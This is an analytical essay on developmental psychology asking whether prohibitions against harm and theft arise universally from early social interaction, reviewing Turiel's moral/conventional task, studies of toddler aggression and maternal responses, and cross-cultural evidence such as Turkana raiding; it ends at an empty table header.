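# Do norms against harm and theft emerge universally from early social interaction?

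## The claim and the premises it rests on

Psychologists study how people come to judge some ways of treating others as right and others as wrong. One influential explanation is that children work out a few basic prohibitions for themselves, especially those against hitting and stealing, from everyday interactions with family and playmates. If these interactions are much alike across societies, children in every society should arrive at the same prohibitions.

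The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel illustrated this answer in 1983 with a nursery school scene in which a child who wants a swing pushes another child off it and hits him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* quotes Turiel's account of how a child watching this could reason. She connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt herself and considers why the other child pushed him. She then compares what happened with what would have happened without the attack, decides the second outcome is better, and infers, without being told, that people ought not to hit each other.

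Suppose the attacker also takes the victim's toy. Children everywhere will learn the same lesson only if they all see scenes like this and attend to the same features, such as the victim's crying rather than who the attacker's parents are. They must also mind that the victim suffers, understand that the toy was his, and count him among the people whom one may not treat this way. Turiel's account takes some of this for granted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it doesn't explain how the child tells valid motives from invalid ones or why she prefers that nobody gets hurt. That preference alone also doesn't logically imply that people ought not to hit.

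### Terms

A norm is a shared standard for what people may, must or must not do. In *Norms*, Williams and Gibbs distinguish such a standard from a statistical average of what people do. Most toddlers in a nursery may hit each other even though the nursery has a norm against hitting. Calling something a norm also doesn't imply approval, since a community's norms can be more or less fair, and some apply only to certain people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*. Similarly, most of this literature uses "moral judgment" for a kind of judgment distinct from those about manners or prudence, and a moral judgment in this sense may be mistaken.

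Three norms matter here, the core prohibitions: against unprovoked harm, against taking what belongs to others, and against domination.

Harm in the swing scene means bodily pain, and "unprovoked" excludes self-defence, retaliation and punishment. According to the entry on moral development in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, but children in different cultures disagree about force used to defend one's honour or on an authority's orders. An insult might therefore count as provocation in some cultures but not in others.

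Theft is taking what belongs to someone else without permission, so it presupposes ownership. The Association for Psychological Science's *Property Values* treats ownership as central to buying, borrowing and stealing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on ownership gives a common account in which owners have the right to use a thing, to decide whether others may use it, and to give or sell it. Feeling that something is one's own does not give a person these rights. Someone who sits at the same library table every day may come to feel that it is hers, but other people are unlikely to take her side if she orders a stranger out of the seat. The swing presumably belongs to the nursery, and the child on it has only a turn. The toy may also be the nursery's, or the boy may have brought it from home, and a child who is watching has to know which before she can recognize a theft. Ownership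 of a toy is not visible in the way that pain in a face is, which is one reason to examine harm and theft separately.

Domination is control of others by force or threat, as opposed to leadership with their consent. Anthropologists draw a similar distinction between dominance and prestige. According to *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science*, influence among egalitarian hunter-gatherers comes largely from prestige. The same paper cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who thought that people in such societies are as competitive as anyone else, and that the others together have enough power to keep would-be rulers in check. In a nursery, a boy dominates if he announces that nobody may use the swing without his permission and the others obey out of fear. A girl whom the others follow because she invents good games is leading with their consent. The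 boy may never need to hit anyone, so a child could learn that hitting is wrong and still not object to what he does.

Much of the disagreement over whether norms against harm and theft are universal is about their scope, meaning whom they protect and in what circumstances they apply.

### Four grades of universality

Scholars usually sort universals by how many societies have the trait. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on cultural universals separates absolute universals, which appear in all human populations, from near-universals such as the ability to make fire, which appear in most, and from statistical universals, which appear in more than some set share. A count of this kind leaves open how much the societies agree on. With a norm there are four things to agree on, and each grade asks for more than the one before:

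1. Existence: every society has some prohibition of this kind.
2. Acts: the prohibited acts are the same.
3. People: the protected people are the same.
4. Weight: the norm has the same force against competing duties, such as loyalty or obedience.

Societies can easily agree in having some norm against harm and some norm against theft. For theft, this may be true almost by definition, since a society in which owners may keep others off their property already has some norm against taking it.

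The Turkana, herders in the dry savanna of northern Kenya, have a norm against taking other people's livestock, but it does not cover the livestock of the neighbouring Pokot. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) reports that Turkana norms deter cattle raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana and promote raids on other ethnic groups. According to Arizona State University, hundreds of men from different villages may join one raiding party, and a man who shows cowardice can expect a beating and a fine from his age mates. An LAist report on the Turkana and the Pokot lists wealth, revenge and bragging rights among the motives for raiding.

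Handley and Mathew's method gives some reason to think that the disagreement over raiding is about people rather than acts, although the Turkana may see a raid as an act of war and not as theft. They presented 16 short scenarios to nearly 800 members of four herding groups, including the Turkana. In each scenario, the main character could help a stranger or refuse, or could harm him or refrain, for instance by stealing his livestock or leaving it alone. The act stayed the same, but depending on the respondent, the stranger came from the main character's own clan, another clan of the same ethnic group, or a neighbouring ethnic group. Respondents then said whether the main character had done right or wrong.

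Approval of the cooperative choice was lower when the two groups' norms differed more. Handley and Mathew measured this difference as the share of the total variation in norms that lies between two groups rather than within them. When that share rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a respondent would approve of cooperation nearly halved. Only four of the 16 scenarios concerned harm, so the finding is mostly about help, although approval rates did not differ significantly between the harm and help scenarios. The Rendille, a small and militarily weak group, however, approved of cooperating with the stronger Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan. Handley and Mathew connect this with the Rendille's need to stay on good terms with the Samburu, which suggests that alliances can also affect whom a norm covers.

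Raiding also bears on how much weight norms against harm and theft carry. Herders know the harm it does. In one Turkana area, it accounts for half of all deaths among adult men, and elders sometimes try to negotiate peace. But a man who would rather leave his neighbours' cattle alone has to weigh that wish against his obligations to his age mates, who enforce them with beatings.

### The argument in five premises

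The claim that early social interaction leads every child to the core prohibitions, and would lead other learners there too, breaks down into five premises:

1. Small children everywhere meet similar episodes of harm, taking and force.
2. They come to hold prohibitions that do not rest on authority.
3. These prohibitions agree across cultures in content and scope.
4. Learning from interaction explains the agreement.
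5. A different kind of learner, given varied interaction, would reach the same norms.

Evidence for one premise is often no evidence for the next. Children everywhere might experience the same episodes but draw different lessons from them. They might also agree that hitting is wrong but disagree about who may be hit, in which case premise 3 would be true about the norm's existence but false about whom it protects. The answers could also differ between harm, theft and domination.

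Premise 4 is about causes, and we can't tell why societies share a norm just from the fact that they share it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on universals gives three ways a trait can become widespread. People may develop it whatever their surroundings, as seems to be the case with smiling. One society may adopt it from another, as happened with domesticated dogs. Or separate societies may arrive at it independently. A prohibition of theft could become universal in this third way because groups with herds or stored food fare badly without one, regardless of what their children notice while playing together.

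Premises 1 and 4 are also in tension, because adults' reactions are part of the episode. If families everywhere respond to hitting with alarm and scolding, children's experiences are similar, as premise 1 requires. But then a child who reasons about the victim's pain and a child who merely absorbs the scolding will end up with the same norm, and the more uniform the adults' reactions are, the harder it is to tell which process produced it.

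Premise 5 could be false even if the other four were true, because it extends a finding about human children to other kinds of learners, such as artificial systems. In Turiel's account, the watching child draws on her own memory of pain. A learner that has never been in pain would need another source for whatever that memory contributes.

### Piaget and Kohlberg

The two founders of the field denied premise 2 for small children. Jean Piaget, in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), and later Lawrence Kohlberg held that moral thinking develops in stages. On their view, children in the earliest stage see morality as a set of rules that others impose and enforce, and think that behaving well means doing what adults say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kohlberg thought that children between about two and a half and six call an act wrong because they know it is likely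 to bring punishment, and that they mean little more than that by "wrong".

Both men thought that children outgrow this. According to the summary of *Moral Judgment*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, Piaget held that children at first rigidly accept what authorities dictate, and later come to understand that rules arise from social interaction and that people can change them. In his account, children owe this advance more to their peers than to adults. The stage theories also made a claim about intentions, which Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) describe as the view that young children judge an act by its outcome alone, and that between the ages of six and ten a concept based on intent fully replaces the one based on outcome.

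If Kohlberg was right, agreement among four-year-olds in different countries would mostly reflect which acts adults there punish, and would be little evidence of what children can work out for themselves. Later research counted against him and Piaget on this point. Cushman and colleagues cite several studies in which children as young as three took intent into account once experimenters removed confounding features from the stories. Turiel, a former student of Kohlberg's, doubted that small children have only one idea of wrongness. He devised the moral/conventional task, an interview that tests whether children think an act would still be wrong if no rule or authority forbade it. Most children pass it by their fourth birthday. In *Development of Moral Cognition*, Forbes, Kaufman and Killen (2024) name two standing criticisms of Piaget and Kohlberg, that they underestimated very young children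 and that they tested their theories on demographically narrow samples. The second criticism matters at least as much here, because a claim about all children needs evidence from children raised in a wide range of circumstances.

### Three families of explanation

Constructivists, including Piaget, Kohlberg and Turiel, hold that children work out norms by reasoning about their interactions. Turiel and his colleagues developed a version called social domain theory, in which children build separate concepts of morality and convention from different kinds of experience. On this account, hitting gets its moral status from the injury and distress that children see it cause (Rottman and Young, 2015).

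Nativism is the view that some moral content, or some of the mechanisms for acquiring it, is innate. Its defenders point to six-month-old infants who reach for a helpful puppet over an obstructive one. According to Forbes and colleagues, nativists infer from this that infants have a moral sense that does not depend on specific experiences of being helped or harmed.

Cultural learning means acquiring norms from other people through instruction, imitation and sanction. On this view, the decisive event at the swing is the angry teacher's arrival, and children in two societies will agree about norms roughly as much as their elders do.

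Few researchers now hold any of these views in pure form. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on moral development, even contemporary nativists accept that cultural learning helps develop what is innate. Researchers still disagree about how much each process contributes. The balance may differ between norms about pain and norms about property, because an infant can feel pain but may need someone to explain property to her.

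## What happens when infants hit, and how families respond

The first premise is that small children everywhere encounter similar episodes of harm in ordinary life. The child in Turiel's nursery scene only watches such an episode, but by that age most children have hit, bitten or kicked someone themselves, usually at home, and their families have reacted. Psychologists have filmed and counted these episodes in a few Western countries, so we know fairly well what an infant there could learn from hitting, but much less about what infants elsewhere could learn.

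### How often infants use force

*Early childhood aggression* (Alink, 2006) describes a survey of the parents of 2,253 Dutch children aged about one, two or three. The parents went through a list of 11 behaviours that could hurt people or animals or damage objects, and marked those they had seen in the past two months. According to the mothers, 52% of one-year-olds had done at least one, compared with 80% of two-year-olds and 78% of three-year-olds. Fathers reported somewhat less. When the researchers followed up 271 of the children a year later, scores had risen between the ages of one and two, stayed about level between two and three, and fallen between three and four. Most of these toddlers were not especially violent, and the average score from mothers was about 2.4 out of 22.

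Richard Tremblay, whose work prompted much of this research, had asked mothers of 17-month-olds similar questions in a study published in 1999. Nearly 80% of the children had already shown some physical aggression. Tremblay later argued that because children start so early, they probably don't learn to hit but do have to learn to stop. Albert Bandura's social learning theory, by contrast, holds that children pick up aggression through imitation and reinforcement. Alink points out that Tremblay relied on mothers to remember when the hitting began, and that a child's current behaviour may affect their memories. But if Tremblay is right that children don't have to learn to hit, we should expect infants to do so even in societies that no researcher has surveyed.

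Rates look lower when researchers watch infants only briefly. At laboratory birthday parties for one-year-olds, Hay, Paine, Perra and colleagues (2021), in *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, saw 20% of the infants use bodily force on another child. Most of this was pushing and pulling, and only 6% hit or tried to bite. Half the infants offered toys to others, and those who offered more also tended to use slightly more force, which suggests that the force wasn't hostile. When the children came back at two and a half, they used much less force.

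Much of infants' hitting has no obvious trigger. For *Infants’ Unprovoked Acts of Force Toward Others* (2015), Dahl asked 74 American mothers to describe a recent occasion when their child had harmed someone. About three quarters described an unprovoked act, according to *Most acts of aggression by toddlers are unprovoked* (Jarrett, 2015). Dahl also filmed 26 other infants at home and recorded 172 acts of force. Of these, 49% were deliberate and unprovoked, meaning that nobody had just restrained the child, hit them or refused them something. The 49% figure is probably the better guide, because a mother who has to pick one occasion may well pick an unprovoked act.

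Dahl's dissertation on the same 26 families, *Mothers' orientations to infants' moral, prudential, and pragmatic transgressions* (2014), reports that infants showed distress during 36% of provoked acts of force and none of the unprovoked ones. Of the 22 children he saw at all three ages, 18 used force without provocation at least once. Dahl puts the average at one unprovoked act every two hours, or about 35 a week.

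It is hard to say why infants hit. One mother told Dahl and a colleague that her 18-month-old would get excited while playing and suddenly whack her parents in the face. Dahl thinks many such acts are exploratory or a bid for attention, and that in others the child misjudges his strength, as when he means to stroke the dog but hits it. In *Theoretical Implications of a Joint Look at Early Prosocial and Aggressive Tendencies*, Dahl and Martinez suggest that infants may use unprovoked force to start an interaction. Under any of these explanations, the infant does not yet have a settled aversion to hurting people.

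Provoked and unprovoked force also change differently with age. In the filmed families, provoked acts rose steadily, from 0.69 per visit at 14 months to 1.32 at 24 months. Unprovoked acts rose from 0.85 to 1.42 at 19 months, then fell to 1.27. Dahl suggests the decline could mean the children were beginning to acquire a norm against harming others. But the drop is small, and fewer children took part in the last visit. The surveys of older children are better evidence that hitting declines, but they don't separate provoked from unprovoked acts.

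### Mothers' responses in 26 homes

These infants regularly harmed others without provocation, which the core prohibition forbids, so their families had many chances to object. *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016) used the films to compare how mothers responded to harm and to other misbehaviour.

The families lived in a metropolitan area in the western United States, and each had at least one older child under eight. An observer visited for two and a half hours, including a meal, when the infant was 14 months old. Twenty-four of the families took part again at 19 months and 22 at 24 months. The observer asked mothers to carry on as usual, kept her distance, and recorded each time the mother tried to stop the infant or criticized what the infant had done. When the reason was unclear, the observer phoned the mother afterwards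 to ask. Assistants who did not know Dahl's hypotheses then coded the films.

The coders sorted the situations by the mother's concern. Some infants were harming someone. Others were endangering themselves, for instance by climbing on the furniture, which Dahl calls a prudential transgression. The rest were committing pragmatic transgressions, which merely cause inconvenience, such as spilling food or playing with something breakable. Mothers intervened about ten times an hour over these three kinds of behaviour, and 56% of those interventions concerned inconvenience, while 6% concerned harm. Dahl left out property disputes and breaches of convention because they made up only 3% and 2% of everything the coders saw. Infants in these homes could compare hitting with mess and danger many times a day, but they had few chances to compare it with breaking a convention or to hear their mothers object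 that a toy belonged to someone else.

| | Harm to others | Danger to the infant | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of situations | 120 | 699 | 1,042 |
| Mothers' interventions that were physical | 18% | 15% | 11% |
| Mothers' commands that were direct ("Don't hit") | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Situations in which the mother tried to distract the infant | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Situations in which she compromised or gave in | 2.5% | 7% | 10% |
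| Situations in which the infant stopped at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |
| Situations in which the infant protested | 3% | 5% | 7% |

Mothers were firmest about harm on every measure, although some of the differences are small. Fewer than half of them used physical intervention more often for harm than for other situations. The difference in concessions is clearer. Mothers made concessions in about three of the 120 situations involving harm and in roughly 107 of those involving inconvenience. They also comforted an upset infant, or acknowledged what he wanted, in about half of the conflicts over inconvenience and almost never after he had harmed someone. But infants rarely got upset in the harm situations, so this last comparison is based on about a dozen cases.

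Mothers were firmer about hitting than about dangerous acts, even though Dahl's coders judged that the dangerous acts could have hurt someone more (an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 2.1 for the harmful acts). Dahl gives three reasons for the firmness. Parents consider the prohibition on hitting especially important. A gate will keep a child off the stairs, but only his own restraint will stop him from hitting a brother beside him. And a child who falls off a couch finds out at once why he shouldn't climb on it, whereas hitting someone doesn't hurt the hitter. The films fit the second reason, since mothers stepped in only after the act in a third of the harm situations, compared with 7% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the inconvenient ones.

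The infants' own behaviour is harder to interpret. They stopped more readily and protested less when the issue was harm, even when the mother had not physically held them back. Dahl considers this consistent with infants already being sensitive to the difference between harm and other issues. But they may also have stopped hitting more readily because they had less to give up. A blow is over in a second, so an infant loses very little by not repeating it, whereas one who has to leave a cupboard alone loses something he was enjoying.

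All these percentages cover only the cases in which a mother stepped in, and often she didn't. Of the 172 acts of force recorded, 78 drew no response from the mother, in some cases because she was in another room. Dahl's dissertation summarizes a different study in which mothers responded to harmful acts more often, 85% of the time, and to 62% of dangerous acts and 46% of merely inconvenient ones. In both studies, infants did not get a reaction every time they hit.

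The sample was also narrow. Most of the caregivers had a college degree, and all the families came from a university's list of people interested in research. Some mothers may have responded more forcefully to hitting because a stranger was filming. But according to Dahl's dissertation, a student who reanalysed the films found that both the generally stricter and the generally milder mothers were more forceful about harm than about anything else.

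### What could set hitting apart from spilling

A toddler will hear "no" both when she hits her brother and when she tips her milk onto the floor, so she needs some other sign to learn that hitting is wrong in a different way.

Commands alone would be a poor guide to which misdeeds are harmful. Mothers gave a direct command in 78% of the harm situations, but also in 75% of the dangerous ones and 70% of the inconvenient ones. Dangerous and inconvenient situations were also far more common, so only about 7% of the situations in which an infant heard a direct command had to do with harm. Dahl's dissertation suggests that an infant may be able to tell hitting from spilling before anyone reacts, because hitting always involves force against someone's body. She would then only have to learn from the reactions which of the two is more serious. Concessions could help with that, since over many months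 she would find that her mother sometimes bargains about mess but almost never about hitting.

An infant may learn more from the tone of a prohibition than from its words. Dahl and three colleagues found that when mothers told infants to stop, they were most likely to sound stern and angry after harm and fearful after danger. They often used a loving or playful tone after inconvenience. Mild irritation was about equally common in all three cases. Dahl and Tran (2016), in *Vocal Tones Influence Young Children’s Responses to Prohibitions*, played children stern and cheerful prohibitions, and most children guessed that the stern ones were about a moral transgression and the cheerful ones about a pragmatic one.

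Mothers also gave reasons in about 40% of the situations. When they explained why they were stopping harm, they mentioned the injury to the other person 63% of the time, which they almost never did when stopping anything else. This would be an excellent clue that harm differs from other misbehavior if the child understood it, but a 14-month-old may not grasp the difference between "you hurt your sister" and "you spilled the milk".

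The sister's crying is a direct sign that she is hurt, and spilled milk produces no such sign. Dahl's 2016 paper describes an experiment, which he and three other researchers presented in 2015, that tested how signs of pain affect children's judgments. Preschoolers watched an unfamiliar action that either hurt a puppet or made a box produce a sound, and in both cases an adult forbade it. Those who had seen the puppet in pain treated the action as a moral violation. The others thought that it broke a convention or that there was nothing wrong with it. The adult's prohibition was the same for both groups, so the pain must have made the difference. However, these children were considerably older than the infants in the films, and one-year-olds don't respond to distress very reliably. In one study that Dahl cites, 14-month-olds tried to help or comfort a distressed person only about 20% of the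 time.

Victims can also hit back, and other people can get angry. Jarrett reports that unprovoked acts were especially likely to draw a negative reaction from parents or siblings. Dahl says an ordinary blow has no immediate bad consequence for the person who strikes it, but retaliation provides one. Older siblings in the films also sometimes hit the infants first, so an infant with a brother or sister may know what being hit feels like well before she can understand an explanation of why it is wrong. How she might get from these experiences to a norm is a separate question.

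### Other communities

Some of these signals should be available in any society, because people who get hurt tend to cry out or hit back whatever their customs. But firm commands, stern voices and a refusal to bargain depend on adults' varying views of how to treat a one-year-old.

Even the counts of hitting come from a small set of similar countries. Swit, Fite and Harty compared the United States with Aotearoa New Zealand in *Zooming in on Early Aggression* and found physical aggression common among young children in both. Two wealthy, mostly English-speaking countries are weak evidence that this is true everywhere. Tremblay's argument that infants hit without learning to gives some reason to expect the same elsewhere, but this inference still needs to be checked by observation.

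Dahl expects that caregivers in other cultures, too, will on average insist more on the prohibition against harm than on others, because his reasons for the firmness apply to some degree in any family. This is plausible, but the contrast in the films was partly with prohibitions on dangerous acts, and parents in many societies worry much less about danger. Lancy's *Playing With Knives* describes a range of societies where adults tolerate risky behaviour in toddlers and allow or even encourage them to handle sharp tools. A child there won't often hear her mother forbid something dangerous, so if adults do object to hitting, the objection might stand out more than it does in California. If they don't object, she will have to learn from the victim's reaction.

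Dahl notes in his 2016 paper that the anthropologist Jean Briggs found that the Inuit families she lived with rarely corrected very young children outright. He mentions similar accounts of adults indulging small children among the Aka, central African foragers, and among Sinhala families in Sri Lanka. If that leniency extends to hitting, infants in these families would not get the firm intervention that was so common in the American homes, at least for their first few years. But these accounts are about misbehaviour or indulgence in general, not hitting in particular. The Sinhala study, for example, was about how mothers respond when children want something, and a parent who gives in to a toddler's demand for food may still object when he bites his cousin.

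The clearest case of adults encouraging hitting involves retaliation. Peggy Miller and Linda Sperry studied low-income mothers who urged their toddlers to hit back if another child hit them. According to Dahl's dissertation, these mothers did not encourage unprovoked harm. Their children would have learned a different response to being hit than the Berkeley children did, but perhaps much the same rule about hitting first. This case is therefore evidence against a universal norm that forbids all hitting, but not against the narrower prohibition on unprovoked harm at issue here.

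Researchers may also be wrong to focus on mothers. Scheidecker, in *Parents, Caregivers, and Peers*, spent time with children under three in a rural community in Madagascar. He disputes the usual assumption that parents are the most important people in a small child's life, arguing that other caregivers, siblings and playmates provide different experiences that matter just as much. Where toddlers spend most of the day with other children, a child who hits might typically be hit back, or an older girl might separate the two. A film of mothers at mealtimes would not show this.

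Evidence on this is scarce. Lew-Levy and colleagues, who reviewed how children in foraging societies learn social norms, found that few researchers had examined whether anyone teaches them these norms. Dahl has called for studies of other cultures and of settings such as playgrounds. Testing premise 1 properly would require counting acts of force in several small-scale societies, as he did in California, and recording who was nearby and what each of them did. Until then, the premise's claims about the infant's blow and the victim's reaction are reasonably safe, but its claim about how everyone else responds is largely untested.

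*Modeling children's moral development in postwar Taiwan through naturalistic observations* describes an episode recorded in 1959 in which hitting drew a different response. A boy mispronounces a word, and another child teases him until he gets angry, hits the other child lightly and tells him to quit it. The others keep laughing, and the teasing continues. The boy then tickles the other child, and soon the two are wrestling. These children were old enough to talk and tease, and the blow was mild and provoked, so the episode is not direct evidence of how people treat infants who hit. But a toddler who grew up in such a group would see some blows that made nobody cry and brought no scolding, and she would have to work out which ones were serious.

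## How young children tell harm from broken convention

Once children can talk, researchers can ask them what they think of hitting instead of inferring it from their behaviour. Premise 2 is that small children come to hold prohibitions that do not rest on authority, and the moral/conventional task tests this fairly directly. If Kohlberg was right that small children equate wrongness with punishment, a four-year-old should stop thinking that hitting is wrong once she hears that the teacher allows it.

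### The interview

An interviewer begins with a vignette, a very short story about something a child of that age could have seen happen. Questions about four things follow. Their wording varies with the child's age and culture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they run roughly like this:

1. Wrongness: was it all right to do that?
2. Authority independence: would it be all right if the teacher said there was no rule against it?
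3. Generalization: would it be all right at another school, in another country or at another time?
4. Reasons: why is it wrong?

Suppose the story is about a boy who hits another boy to get a swing. A typical four-year-old says this was wrong because hitting hurts. She says it would still be wrong at a school far away, or if the teacher had told everyone that the school has no rule against hitting.

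In a story about stealing, a girl might take a toy car from a boy's bag and keep it. The typical answers follow the same pattern, but the second question is harder to interpret because a teacher can often decide whose turn it is with a toy, or announce that everything in the room is shared, whereas she cannot make a punch painless. A child who accepts the taking once the teacher has allowed it may think the car no longer belongs to the boy. The interviewer therefore has to make clear that the car is still his and that only the rule about taking has changed.

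Most children also think it is wrong for a boy to wear pyjamas to school. But they typically say it would be fine if the head teacher allowed it, or at a school where people dress that way. Their reasons for calling it wrong are that there is a rule, that nobody else does it, or that he will get into trouble.

Turiel classifies a child's judgment as moral if the child thinks the act is wrong whatever the authorities say, and wrong in other places and times. He classifies it as conventional if the child thinks the wrongness depends on authority and applies only locally. He calls the child's answers about authority and generalization "criterion judgments" and analyses the child's reasons separately. He took both criteria from philosophers who were trying to define morality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that those philosophers never agreed on them. Their disagreement matters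 for whether four-year-olds make genuinely moral judgments, but it matters less for premise 2, which requires only that the children's prohibitions don't rest on authority.

The task measures only what a child thinks the wrongness of an act depends on, so even a clear pass doesn't show where she got the norm. A girl may learn from her teacher that whales are mammals without believing that whales would turn into fish if the teacher changed her mind. In the same way, she may learn from her mother that hitting is wrong and conclude that it would be wrong whatever her mother said.

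### When children begin to draw the distinction

Turiel and others ran many studies of this kind between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, including a 1981 study of preschoolers by Judith Smetana, one of his main collaborators. The results overwhelmingly matched Turiel's prediction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and by age four most children responded differently to the two kinds of transgression. Researchers have since reported the pattern in several countries and religions, in autistic children, and in maltreated children, who might well have concluded from their own treatment that powerful people are allowed to hurt others.

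In a study that followed preschoolers for a year, Smetana (2012) summarizes earlier research as showing that children can tell harm from broken convention at age three, and more reliably by four. She limits this to transgressions that are familiar, hypothetical and prototypical, which leaves out many kinds of harm.

A meta-analysis of 18 studies, with 2,707 children and 95 effect sizes, found a moderate effect overall, less striking than the early reports. Children were more likely to think moral transgressions were wrong regardless of rules and commands than conventional ones, and more likely to think that moral rules apply elsewhere and can't be changed. A secondary analysis added studies with some missing correlations that the researchers had to estimate, bringing the total to 46 studies and 4,469 children. The average age in both analyses was a little over seven, so they are better evidence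 about schoolchildren than about three-year-olds. The effect size also depended on which moral and conventional rules the studies used.

The meta-analysis found the smallest differences between the two kinds of rule when children judged simple acceptability and deserved punishment. We should expect this if Turiel is right, because wearing pyjamas to school is also unacceptable and may also get a child into trouble. The differences were larger for the criterion judgments. When the researchers analysed each measure separately, only these judgments separated the two kinds of rule more clearly in older children than in younger ones. Researchers who asked only whether hitting is worse than wearing pyjamas would therefore miss most of what is distinctive in children's answers.

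Averages like these don't show when authority independence and generalization each emerge. Generalization may be more fragile than authority independence, although the evidence for this comes from rules that have little to do with harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which Orthodox Jewish children thought that breaking various religious rules would be wrong whatever the authorities said, but did not extend those rules to everyone. American college students judged a disgusting breach of table manners the same way.

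Children seem to recognize moral transgressions as wrong before they reliably recognize conventional ones. *Social knowledge and social reasoning abilities in a neurotypical population and in children with Down syndrome* compared typically developing people in ten age groups. Four-year-olds had significantly more trouble recognizing conventional breaches as inappropriate than moral ones. Judgments of moral breaches improved sharply between ages four and five, while judgments of conventional breaches improved both then and between five and six. Both levelled off near the maximum at seven. Some young children who don't object to pyjamas in class may therefore not yet know that wearing them there is considered inappropriate.

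### Before the age of three and a half

Younger children can't follow questions about what would be wrong if the rules were different, so researchers also watch whether they protest. By age three, children object when someone destroys or throws away another person's property, according to the review *The emergence of human prosociality*.

In *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances from 2.5 to 3.5 years*, psychologists at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich followed 93 children through the year when the distinction seems to emerge. Puppets harmed someone, destroyed property, or sorted objects incorrectly, and the researchers recorded whether the children protested and whether they found the act acceptable.

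Children's judgments of moral and conventional transgressions had a correlation of 0.78 at two and a half, and 0.30 a year later. Piaget and Kohlberg believed that children at first don't distinguish morality from convention and learn to do so later. These figures fit that idea, except that the separation comes years earlier than either of them thought. But the high correlation could also come from toddlers' tendency to give the same answer to every question, in which case it would reflect how they respond to interviews more than their norms.

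The study also used a cross-lagged analysis, which tests whether one measure at the first age predicts a different measure at the second. Judgments about sorting mistakes at two and a half predicted judgments about harm and destruction at three and a half, with a standardized coefficient of 0.48. This fits poorly with social domain theory, in which the two concepts develop from different kinds of experience. Perhaps toddlers first learn that some things are not allowed, and only later distinguish those things by what makes them wrong.

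By contrast, children who protested against harm and destruction at two and a half tended to do so a year later as well (0.40), though protest against wrong sorting was much less stable (0.13). A child's readiness to object to harm may therefore already be fairly stable at an age when her judgments don't yet clearly separate harm from broken convention. Researchers who followed 94 children over the same ages found that protest, emotional arousal, evaluations and views on punishment were only weakly related in toddlers and became more closely related over the year. Most of those children were white and from financially comfortable families.

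How often children protest is a poor guide to how wrong they think something is. CAS LMU's *The rules we live by* reports that small children protest more against breaches of convention than against moral ones. One possible reason is that enforcing a norm risks retaliation, and a puppet that has just hit somebody is more frightening to confront than one that has put a block in the wrong box.

Children's reasons also suggest that they treat conventions as rules from early on. In *The reasons young children give to peers when explaining their judgments* (2018), pairs of three- and five-year-olds had to identify and punish someone who had broken a norm. When the offender had put a yellow toy in a green box, children of both ages mostly justified the punishment by stating the rule, such as "yellow toys must go in the yellow box". This is the kind of reason Turiel expects for a convention, and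 the children gave it to each other rather than to an adult interviewer.

These studies suggest a rough order. By about three, children protest when someone destroys another person's property and begin to separate harm from convention on the criterion questions. Most draw this distinction reliably by four, but it continues to sharpen during the school years.

### Is it only that harm is more serious?

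Hitting hurts someone, but it is also a much more serious offence than wearing pyjamas to school, and mothers in Dahl's films of American families were firmest about it. A child might therefore pass the task because she thinks a teacher can cancel minor rules but not serious ones, without having any idea that harm is special.

In a study presented at a conference in 2002 and described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker used moral and conventional transgressions that children considered equally serious. The children then no longer distinguished the two by whether the wrongness depended on a rule, or by the reasons they gave. They even tended to regard the conventional behaviour as more obligatory. The result is potentially damaging, and I would expect many more studies to have controlled for seriousness than seem to have done so.

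Still, it threatens Turiel's theory more than it threatens premise 2. If children do reason that big rules hold whatever the teacher says, their prohibition of hitting still doesn't depend on the teacher's permission, although the reason has more to do with how serious hitting is than with the victim's pain. The finding that people sometimes give the moral pattern of answers where nobody is harmed also threatens the theory more than the premise. In a 1991 monograph by Turiel and two colleagues, many American students judged incest wrong everywhere and regardless of the law, but typically appealed to what is normal or customary rather than to harm. If the moral pattern isn't exclusive to harm, it can't define morality as Turiel hoped, but a prohibition of hitting could still produce it.

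### Whipped sailors and spanked pupils

The more direct objection to premise 2 is that harm itself often fails the test. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, noticed that these studies used nearly all schoolyard harms, such as pulling hair or pushing someone off a swing. Researchers had chosen such stories because small children could understand them, but kept using them with adults, including imprisoned psychopaths who had killed people, so nobody knew whether adults would treat other harms the same way.

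Kelly and colleagues put a "Four Minute Morality Survey" on the internet and got complete answers from 1,635 adults, mostly living in the United States, with an average age of 28. Each respondent read one short scenario, said whether it was OK for the main character to act that way, and rated the behaviour from 0 (not at all bad) to 9 (very bad). A second page changed the circumstances and repeated the questions. There were nine such pairs, each shown in both orders.

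One pair of scenarios varied the date of a whipping. In the first, an officer on a cargo ship 300 years ago gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on watch, when no law forbids whipping and almost everyone approves of it. In the second, an officer on an American cargo ship does the same in 2004. *On the Morality of Harm* (Stich, Fessler and Kelly, 2009) reports that about 50% of respondents accepted the earlier whipping, compared with 10% for the modern one. The difference was much smaller for slavery, which 11% of respondents said was OK in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% said was OK in the American South. Kelly and colleagues call this difference dramatic too, but it is only four percentage points, and nearly everyone rejected both.

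In six other pairs, the two versions differed in what the authorities had said. In one pair, a teacher spanks a boy who keeps hitting other children. The law and her principal forbid spanking in one version, while in the other there is no such law and the principal has told her she may do it. In another pair, a sergeant roughs up elite soldiers in a mock interrogation meant to prepare them for capture, either against the Pentagon's orders or with his superiors' approval.

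| Act | OK when forbidden | OK when not forbidden | Smallest share who must have changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
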